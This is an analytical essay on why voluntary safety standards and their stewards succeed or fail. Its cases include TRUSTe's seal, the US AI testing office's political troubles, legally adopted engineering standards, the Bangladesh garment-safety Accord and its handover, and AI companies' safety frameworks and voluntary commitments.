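Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor. The company's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

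| Group of websites | Number of sites | Share rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Those with the seal still did significantly worse when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He made this comparison because TRUSTe's members might have run more complicated sites, which could fail more of the tests.

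There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still deserve its seal. The figures therefore measure the protection a visitor would probably expect from a "trust" seal rather than compliance with TRUSTe's rules, though that protection is arguably more important.

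TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, saying that about 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the findings, because a site can improve to get a seal and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

If seals like this are worthless, visitors should eventually learn to ignore them, and websites should stop paying. Edelman suggests this can take a long time because visitors judge a seal by its earlier members and are slow to revise that judgment. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later ratings, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (That is below 5.4 per cent because it covers all members, not just popular sites.) He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had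 to assume that sites hadn't changed. If he is right, the first members' good reputation helped TRUSTe sell seals to worse sites for years, and a steward's healthy income may be poor evidence that its checks still work.

The rival seal in the table, BBBOnLine, was stricter. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. Its members did better than other sites, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Approval was slow, and the programme had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. A strict certifier that depends on fees may fail for lack of customers while a lenient one grows.

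#### The missed annual checks

TRUSTe began as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company in 2008. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. It had also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after the change. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

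The profit motive is an obvious suspect, but the missed checks began two years before TRUSTe became a for-profit company, and its members already compared badly with other sites in January 2006. The nonprofit lived on the same kind of fees. Becoming a company may have made things worse, though the FTC's announcement gives no yearly figures that would show it. A steward's legal form probably matters less than whether the firms it checks also pay it. (The same issue arises over who pays the auditors under the White House accord, the voluntary AI safety agreement signed on 29 September 2026.)

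### CAISSI and its political superiors

A publicly funded steward doesn't depend on paying clients, but politicians control its budget. The Biden administration founded CAISSI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that also runs the National Vulnerability Database. Leading AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it, but it cannot block a model or fine a company. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office tests AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps NIST's staff and industry develop guidelines and voluntary standards. In early 2026, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it opened for comment a draft on how to run automated tests of language models.

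#### The first new name

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the Trump administration was about to rename the institute but keep the word "safety." In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

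Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming "more than cosmetic." The office gained a new task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, but it kept testing models and publishing results, so MacKenzie's description fitted its work fairly well for about a year.

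#### Money, directors and the June order

Congress gave the office up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the office's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. A loan from a federal technology fund brought the year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

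The office lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that some people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, and the office still had no permanent director in November.

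In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the office's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the office to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before their wider release. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that also funds the CVE Program, were to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

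Politicians from both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the two White House officials responsible for cybersecurity and science policy (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that advanced models raised serious security concerns, but argued that published findings help researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible."

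On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick to ask why both directors had gone and why the office couldn't publish its assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He was particularly worried about reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, because the administration had told the office to study both in its own AI plan.

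#### The second new name and the White House

In late September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. The office then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary, so it's weak evidence that the office's purpose changed.

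Changes in who supervises the office matter more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs to help manage the office. On 8 November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

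#### What CAISSI still publishes

CAISSI's publication list on NIST's website includes several items from after the June order, so the same story's claim that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The items include assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the office and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. More recently, the office has published advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft on measuring "uplift," meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

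Work on voluntary guidance continues, as does some reporting on Chinese models. The list contains no assessment of an American model since the June order, but two people familiar with CAISSI's work told Transformer that it still tests American models.

The administration's reported reason for the pause was concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given one such model, Mythos, only to selected organisations so that they could look for security flaws. A detailed report on what a model can do, or on which of its safeguards fail, could help an attacker choose which model to use. This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't require withholding everything. The office could, for instance, announce that a model had passed a danger threshold and keep the details secret.

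Security might also explain why reports on Chinese models continued. Z.ai released both GLM models for anyone to download and test, so an attacker would learn less from a report on them. But an administration that wanted to protect American companies from embarrassment would make the same choice. Neither explanation accounts well for the omission of findings on propaganda, which would hardly help a hacker and would embarrass only Chinese companies.

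Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a test result. The loss so far is that outsiders can't compare CAISSI's results with what American companies say about their own models. This weakens the standard, as the compliance condition predicts. Bad publicity is one of the few penalties a voluntary tester can impose, so s falls when the results stay secret, unless the government itself uses them to punish the company.

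#### The case for being close to power

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could make the office more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

This view has some merit, because independence hadn't given the office much influence. The administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISSI was only "peripherally involved" in those decisions, although it seems to have tested Mythos days before the restrictions. Advisers and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. The British institute has closer ties to its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It has more influence than CAISSI,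 and the companies' reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT 5.6 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found.

Britain is an imperfect comparison, though, because its institute also has far more money and staff. An adviser who takes findings to the prime minister also has a different job from a White House official who decides which findings the public may see. CAISI could gain influence inside the government while losing credibility outside it. The simplest way to reassure outsiders would be to resume publishing its results on American models, including unflattering ones.

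### The bill to put CAISSI into law

CAISSI's present duties aren't written into law, so an administration can change or end them by itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would give the office a legal basis. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

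A law would make the office harder to abolish, and the added stability might help it recruit. The law wouldn't force companies or other agencies to act on the office's findings. It might not protect the office's reports either, because an office inside the Commerce Department still answers to a political appointee, who can withhold a report unless the law requires publication. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether to make the office a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might find safety warnings inconvenient.

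The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a total of $120 million. The annual amount is twice what Congress provided for 2026 but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Congress would still have to vote to provide the authorised money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, but he withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the office needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much new money a bill can authorise.

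## How law, contracts and successors keep a standard going

The bill described above would protect CAISSI as an organisation. Lawmakers can also protect a standard directly by making its text binding, so that public inspectors and courts can enforce it even if the steward does very little. Firms can get a similar effect without legislation by signing a contract that someone else can enforce. If a steward closes, another organisation may take over its work. A law mainly preserves the text and a minimum of compliance, and a contract preserves compliance until it expires. Neither produces new editions or trains new inspectors, so protecting the standard eventually depends on finding a capable successor to the steward.

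### Standards that become law

In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded in 1907 with detailed legal rules for building boilers, and other states began to write their own. A boiler that was legal in one state could then be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee in 1911 to write a single set of rules and published them in 1915. One state after another adopted the code over the following decades.

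Under this arrangement, ASME's committees write and revise the text, a legislature or state board adopts an edition, and inspectors who work for the state or for insurance companies check boilers against it. The state and the insurers supply p and s in the compliance condition, so a budget crisis at ASME wouldn't make ignoring the code more attractive.

The states still rely on ASME for more than the existing text. Few, if any, could write the next edition themselves. They also need it to answer thousands of questions a year about what the code means. Many states require new boilers to carry ASME's stamp, which only ASME-certified manufacturers may use. If ASME stopped certifying manufacturers, a new company could follow the whole code and still be unable to sell a boiler legally in those states.

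For toys, Congress wrote a law that keeps the legal text current. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys sold in the United States, many because of lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 then made ASTM's voluntary toy standard, F963, mandatory. Under the Act, ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) whenever it revises the standard. The new edition becomes law 180 days later, unless the CPSC decides within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. The 2023 edition took effect this way in April 2024.

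OSHA's outdated references to grinding-wheel and forklift standards have the opposite default, because the old edition stays in force until OSHA acts. (Some recent AI laws make a private text binding in yet another way, by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.)

The automatic update works only if ASTM's committee keeps revising the standard. If the committee stopped meeting, laboratories would keep testing toys against the last edition, and the CPSC could still act against toys that failed. But a toy with a new kind of hazard could pass every test, and the CPSC would have to write its own rule to cover it, which usually takes years. The Act refers to ASTM "or its successor entity", so another organisation could take over without a new law, though it would have to find its own funding.

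Automatic updating also gives companies more reason to try to capture a committee. A toymaker that persuaded the committee to weaken a test would also be changing federal law, and the main safeguard would be a 90-day review by a busy agency.

### Free access and the publisher's income

People ought to be able to read the law without paying for it, but ASTM funds its work by selling and licensing its standards. This conflict has produced a series of lawsuits.

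UpCodes, a for-profit startup, runs a website of building codes. In April 2024 it began publishing ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence, as LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026) reports. The standards had become law indirectly, because Philadelphia and many other places had adopted the International Building Code, which cites them. Anyone with a free UpCodes account could read the standards, and paying subscribers could also bookmark and annotate them. ASTM sued for copyright infringement and asked the court to order the standards taken down while the case continued.

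On 7 April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to give that order. The judges thought UpCodes would probably succeed in arguing fair use, an exception to copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). They reasoned that UpCodes was informing people about the law and couldn't do so without copying it. The ruling is preliminary, so ASTM could still win the case. But the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already ruled for the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org in a similar dispute, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*. The new decision applies much the same reasoning to a business.

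The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges confused UpCodes' stated mission with its use of the standards. The alliance speaks for copyright holders, but the objection has some force, since UpCodes republished the text unaltered and ASTM sells the same text to people who, like UpCodes' users, want to know what the law requires.

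How much money ASTM could lose is unclear. The judges wrote that they had "no insight into what percentage of revenue" ASTM earned from standards cited in law. ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards on UpCodes' site. *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*, by the law firm Reed Smith, argues that people in the building industry want the latest guidance. If so, free copies of old editions cost ASTM few sales. The judges accepted that a large loss might deter ASTM from writing and updating standards, which would harm the public.

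The argument about old editions holds only while the law lags behind the standard. Under an arrangement like the one for toys, the current edition is the law, so a free copy competes with the document the publisher most wants to sell. Publishers may therefore lose the most income where lawmakers have done the most to stop the law falling behind the standard. If a publisher earns $10 million a year from documents, 30 per cent of it from current editions that are also law, and free copies replace half of those sales, it loses $1.5 million a year. Some publishers couldn't absorb that for long. ISO's surplus in 2024 was so small that a 1 per cent fall in its document income would have caused a deficit.

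A government that makes a standard binding could pay the publisher for the right to post it. Everyone could then read the law, but the publisher would depend on a public budget instead of its customers, with the risks that CVE and CAISI have faced.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, created the Bangladesh Accord. According to *Update on Bangladesh Accord for Building and Fire Safety* (2020) by Fair Wear, an organisation that assesses how clothing brands treat their suppliers' workers, about 220 brands and importers joined, covering some 1,600 factories.

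Brands joined the Bangladesh Accord voluntarily, but signing it gave them legal duties. The Accord's engineers inspected each factory, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make sure that a factory could afford the repairs, and stop ordering from one that refused to make them. If a brand failed to do this, the unions could take it to a committee of brands and unions, and then to arbitration, a private hearing whose result the courts of the brand's home country could enforce. Factory owners hadn't signed the Accord, but one who refused to make repairs could lose orders from all the signatories at once.

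When two retailers refused to pay their fair share for repairs, the unions started arbitration and won substantial settlements, according to UNI Global Union's *Workers' Rights International Accord*. One settlement, in January 2018, was for $2.3 million.

A contract of this kind can prevent a run of departures like the one that emptied the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, because a brand that leaves early can still owe money. But the protection lasts only as long as the contract, so the unions have to persuade the brands to sign again every few years.

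Fair Wear reports that by the end of May 2018 factories had fixed 85 per cent of the hazards engineers found on their first visits, and by September 2020 they had fixed 91 per cent. Responsible Care never produced results like that in its early years, when it had no working sanctions. But these percentages measure compliance, and without a similar group of factories outside the programme, we can't tell how many hazards owners would have fixed anyway.

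#### A handover under pressure

The contract bound brands in Europe and North America, but the engineers worked in Bangladesh, where it gave them little protection. Smart Jeans, a manufacturer that the Bangladesh Accord had cut off, challenged the decision in court, and Bangladesh's High Court issued an order that would have closed the inspection office in 2018. After repeated postponements, the Accord and the factory owners' association, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), agreed in May 2019 to found a new body together. The agreement allowed the office to stay open for another 281 working days. The new body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over on 1 June 2020.

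Under the written terms, the council inherited the staff, infrastructure, procedures and each factory's list of unfinished repairs. It had to keep publishing inspection results, and its chief safety officer was to be as independent as before. Brands went on paying for the work through a foundation in Amsterdam.

Control changed more. Brands and unions had governed the Bangladesh Accord in equal numbers, and factory owners had no vote. According to IndustriALL's *Accord transition agreement signed in Bangladesh*, the council's board has equal numbers from industry, brands and unions. The unions' share of the votes therefore fell from half to a third, and the owners of the inspected factories gained a third.

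IndustriALL welcomed the agreement, saying it gave "the necessary guarantees." But four other labour groups, which had been non-voting witnesses to the Bangladesh Accord, called the council "woefully unprepared" in a brief published by the Clean Clothes Campaign. The council had started work during the pandemic with none of its senior posts filled, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Can the garment industry’s most important safety programme stay on course?* Six months later, the four groups complained in *BGMEA Issues Statement with False Claims and Unsubstantiated Commitments* that the council published no board minutes or aggregate reports and showed no sign of having started its boiler inspections.

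Factory owners saw the change as Bangladesh taking charge of its own industry. BGMEA's president, Rubana Huq, called the council "an unprecedented national initiative" (Hossain 2020, *Bangladesh*). According to Apparel Resources, BGMEA denied that the board was shutting out labour groups and said it had already set up a committee to bring them into an advisory council.

By 2021 the brands' legal commitments were about to expire, and the global unions threatened to leave the council. UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, said "we can't be a rubber stamp for an industry-brand partnership," according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord unions to withdraw from RMG Council*. That August the brands and unions agreed on a new binding contract, the International Accord, whose signatories also promised to support the council. The threat to leave may have helped the unions more than their third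 of the votes did, because brands that wanted to reassure their customers would have found a council without unions much less useful.

#### Inspections since the handover

The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Update June 2023* (2023) and *RSC Monthly Report November 2025* (2025) both give running totals since 2014, so inspections before and after the handover can be compared. The table below leaves out first inspections because the Bangladesh Accord had to visit every factory for the first time and the council didn't. The monthly averages are calculated from the totals.

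| Period | Follow-up and other inspections | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to May 2020 (Bangladesh Accord) | 39,430 | about 510 |
| June 2020 to June 2023 (council) | 10,401 | about 280 |
| July 2023 to November 2025 (council) | 12,535 | about 430 |

Inspections fell by almost half after the handover and then largely recovered. The pandemic must explain some of the fall, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of the change of steward. In mid-2023 the average factory was inspected about once every eight months, and by late 2025 about once every four or five. The recovery seems to have continued. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives a total of 76,804 inspections by the end of September 2026. If the two organisations count inspections the same way, that implies about 580 a month since November 2025, including first visits.

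In June 2023 the RMG Sustainability Council reported that 91.41 per cent of the initial hazards had been dealt with, but charts in the same report show that this total included repairs that factories had reported and no engineer had yet checked. Engineers had verified only about 83 per cent. Three years later the verified share was 81 per cent, or 87 per cent with unchecked repairs, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The lower figures don't prove that factories have regressed, because the council began using a new method in January 2026 and factories join and leave the programme all the time.

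An average can also hide slow progress on the repairs that matter most. In June 2023, 96 per cent of factories had removed lockable gates that could trap workers in a fire, but only about 28 per cent had a fire alarm system that was installed, tested and in service. Removing a gate costs much less than wiring a whole building. By June 2026 engineers had verified 55 per cent of the repairs needed to fire alarms. The first alarm figure is a share of factories and the second is a share of individual findings, but together they suggest real progress on a job that should have been finished years ago.

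The boiler inspections that labour groups had asked about eventually began. By June 2026 engineers had examined 3,128 of the 4,007 boilers in the programme and found critical defects in 641. Factories had repaired about half of those to the engineers' satisfaction, and the rest were shut down temporarily or for good. Less serious boiler faults are taking longer. Factories said they had dealt with 73 per cent of all boiler findings, but engineers, who started regular follow-up visits in June 2025, had confirmed only 13 per cent.

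The council also still imposes sanctions. In November 2025 it moved three factories to the last stage of its warning procedure, which requires brands to stop buying from them.

On this evidence, the predictions of collapse were wrong, at least for inspections. The labour groups' worry about independence is harder to dismiss. In February 2025, three of them argued in the Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* that factory owners' power over the council was putting workers' lives at risk. The number of inspections is not enough to tell whether they were right, because an engineer under pressure can make just as many visits and overlook more hazards.

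A dispute over complaints gives some idea of the owners' influence. The council already handled workers' complaints about health and safety, and in November 2025 it planned to start accepting complaints about wages, overtime and other matters. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) reports that BGMEA advised its members not to respond to such requests. According to the International Accord, the expansion was on hold by February 2026 while the council worked towards a slower rollout approved by its board. The Accord gave readiness and avoiding duplication as the reasons. Owners might reasonably say that a safety inspectorate had no mandate to settle pay disputes. Still, the firms it inspected had refused to cooperate, and the council had postponed the expansion for the time being.

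The brands have stayed, and the International Accord (2026) had 300 signatories by September 2026, more than any earlier agreement in the series. But its Bangladesh section runs only until 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal. Hundreds of factories had yet to finish their repairs.

The contract also protects only people whose employers sell to a signatory. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people, who were trapped by locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, no signatory had listed either site as a supplier, so the council had never inspected them.

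### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Many North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, would not accept the Bangladesh Accord's legal commitments. In 2013 they founded their own five-year programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and dropped those that refused to make repairs, but it was an agreement among companies, and unions couldn't take a member to arbitration for failing to meet its obligations. The Alliance closed in 2018, as planned, and some of its former members set up another monitoring body, Nirapon.

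The Alliance took part in the only randomised study among the cases here. Bangladesh amended its labour law in 2013 to require safety committees, in which workers and managers look for hazards together, but many factories ignored the requirement. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers to test whether pressure from foreign customers would make factories comply. The Alliance began enforcing the rule in 41 factories chosen at random from a sample of 84.

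Boudreau's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* found that enforcement by multinationals significantly improved compliance with the law and led to a small but statistically significant improvement in indicators of factory safety. An earlier draft, *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2020), found no sign that the committees made factories much less efficient. In that draft, the gains came from better-managed factories. Badly managed factories improved neither compliance nor safety, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

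Random assignment makes this better evidence than the studies of Responsible Care. All 84 factories were under the same law, so the difference between the two groups came from enforcement. A legislature that turns a voluntary standard into law without paying for inspectors may therefore get only part of the compliance it expects. The result for badly managed factories suggests that contracts have limits too, because a customer's threat doesn't give a manager the ability to run a useful committee.

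The study doesn't measure durability directly, because it compared factories with and without enforcement rather than following factories after their enforcer had left. The Alliance's closure would have been a good opportunity to find out whether the committees kept meeting once the buyers stopped asking about them.

### Software projects that lose their developers

Open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, provides evidence on how often a successor appears. Popular projects often depend on one or two people, as OpenSSL did before Heartbleed, and those people can leave at any time.

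Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They identified each project's core developers, roughly the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half of its files. In 57 per cent of the projects, there was only one core developer. They counted a project as having lost its core developers if all of them had stopped contributing at least a year before the project's most recent contribution. Such a project counted as surviving if at least one new core developer later took over.

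Of the 1,932 projects, 315 had lost all their core developers at some point, and 128 of those (41 per cent) survived. In 86 per cent of the surviving projects, one new core developer was enough to keep the work going. About half of the survivors relied only on people who had contributed before the loss, while newcomers helped to maintain the rest.

Of the surviving projects, 64 per cent gained new core developers within a year and another 23 per cent in the second year. The chance of finding a successor fell over the first three years: about 26 per cent of the 315 projects found one in the first year, about 13 per cent of those still without one did in the second, and about 6 per cent of the remainder did in the third. Some projects had lost their core developers only recently, so a few may have found successors after the study ended.

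The 41 per cent figure is rough for other reasons. The definition of a loss excludes projects that received no contributions after their core developers left. These are the most complete failures, so leaving them out makes survival look more common. On the other hand, about 18 per cent of core developers had at some point returned after more than a year without contributing, so some "losses" were probably just long breaks. Survival here also means only that somebody was doing substantial work on the code, not that the code was safe to use.

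Avelino and colleagues also emailed the new core developers, and 33 replied. The most common reason for taking over, given by 53 per cent of those who answered the question, was that they used the software themselves. One had struggled with bugs in his own products and decided to fix them for everybody. The most common source of help, mentioned by 41 per cent, was friendly and active owners or members. The main obstacles were lack of time and, for 19 per cent, difficulty getting permission to change the official copy, sometimes because the only people who could give it had disappeared. The survey missed everyone who tried to rescue a project and failed, so it doesn't show how successful rescues differed from unsuccessful ones.

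A willing successor can also be dangerous. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor had spent about two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer, gained control over new releases and hidden the back door in them.

#### Why inspections are harder to take over

Anyone who wants to rescue an open-source project can copy the code and start fixing it immediately, without asking permission. If the fixes are good, other users can switch to the new copy. The rescuer can do the work in their spare time and benefits as soon as their own software works again.

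A successor cannot copy factory inspections from its predecessor. It needs trained engineers, money to pay them every month, and owners who will let them into the building. The organisation must pay for this even though the inspections mostly protect other people. Buyers must also be willing to act on the engineers' reports, which in Bangladesh meant that some 200 brands had to be willing to stop buying. Even then, a court can shut the operation down, as the Bangladesh Accord's experience showed.

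Because an official name is hard to copy, a developer who can't change the official version has to persuade users to move to another one. The CVE Foundation would have faced a similar problem because it didn't own the CVE trademark.

### What a successful handover needs

A successor must be able to build on the old steward's work. For software, an open licence is enough. For a standard, the successor needs the right to publish and revise the text, and for an inspection scheme it also needs the records. The RMG Sustainability Council knew on its first day which factories still lacked fire doors or alarms, because it had inherited every factory's repair list. Without those lists, engineers would have had to inspect some 1,600 factories again during a pandemic. A steward that publishes its records while it is still working well makes the handover much easier and also lets outsiders check whether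 the successor is doing worse.

The successor also needs money before it starts. The brands' existing fees covered the council's first year, which gave the Bangladesh Accord's foundation time to propose a new agreement. The ergonomics standard was abandoned when its text was nearly finished because nobody took over the cost of completing it. Volunteers can work without a budget when the work is small and useful to them, as they do on many software projects, but relying on unfunded volunteers is a poor plan for a laboratory or an inspectorate.

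Finally, the standard's users need a reason to follow the new steward. Programmers follow whoever keeps the code working. Garment factories cooperated with the council because the same brands were still buying, and the brands stayed because they had signed a contract and didn't want another Rana Plaza in their supply chain. When a standard mainly benefits people other than those who follow it, a new steward will usually need comparable pressure behind it, such as a law, a large customer or an enforceable promise.

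These conditions come from a handful of cases and cover only whether a successor can do the job, not whether it will stay independent. The council had the records, the funding and the backing of the brands' orders, but it gave factory owners a third of the votes. Negotiators of a handover should probably give as much attention to who gets seats on the new board as to the budget.

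## AI safety frameworks kept by the companies themselves

In Bangladesh, brands and unions could pass factory inspections to a new organisation. A handover is much harder for frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they maintain the standards they have to follow. Most of them have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the frameworks.

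### How a framework works

A framework begins with capability thresholds. Each describes something a model could do that would make it dangerous without extra protection, such as helping a person with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company then tests its models, for instance by checking whether novices get further with a model's help than without it. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards ready before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before it develops the model further. For biological weapons, these usually include filters that block dangerous answers and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

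Somebody has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

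The people who run a company can usually change its safety framework. Suppose a model reaches a threshold in the framework, and the required safeguards need another six months. Waiting would cost the company $3 billion in sales. Releasing the model in breach of the framework would cost $5 billion in lost trust, but rewriting the framework first, with a reasoned explanation, would cost only $1 billion. The company therefore rewrites the framework and releases the model. An auditor who then compared the company's conduct with its framework would find full compliance, even though the public had lost the protection that the old text promised.

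Companies need to revise their frameworks because AI changes quickly, and a fixed text would go out of date much sooner than the 1970 grinding-wheel standard did. Some revisions add protection, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company has corrected a bad rule or removed an inconvenient one.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

Before most companies had frameworks, the Biden White House collected a shorter set of commitments from them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased weights and sharing information about risks. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

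In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and looked for evidence of compliance that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

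The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that area as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because with 11 companies at zero and none of the other five above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 per cent.

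These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its model weights well but say little about it, since details could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, though half of the 16 made no models that produce either.

The results on individual indicators are more informative than the average. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This is roughly what the compliance condition predicts when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

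The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration have outlasted it, since President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. It is unknown whether the companies still comply, because the study's evidence ends three weeks before the change of government.

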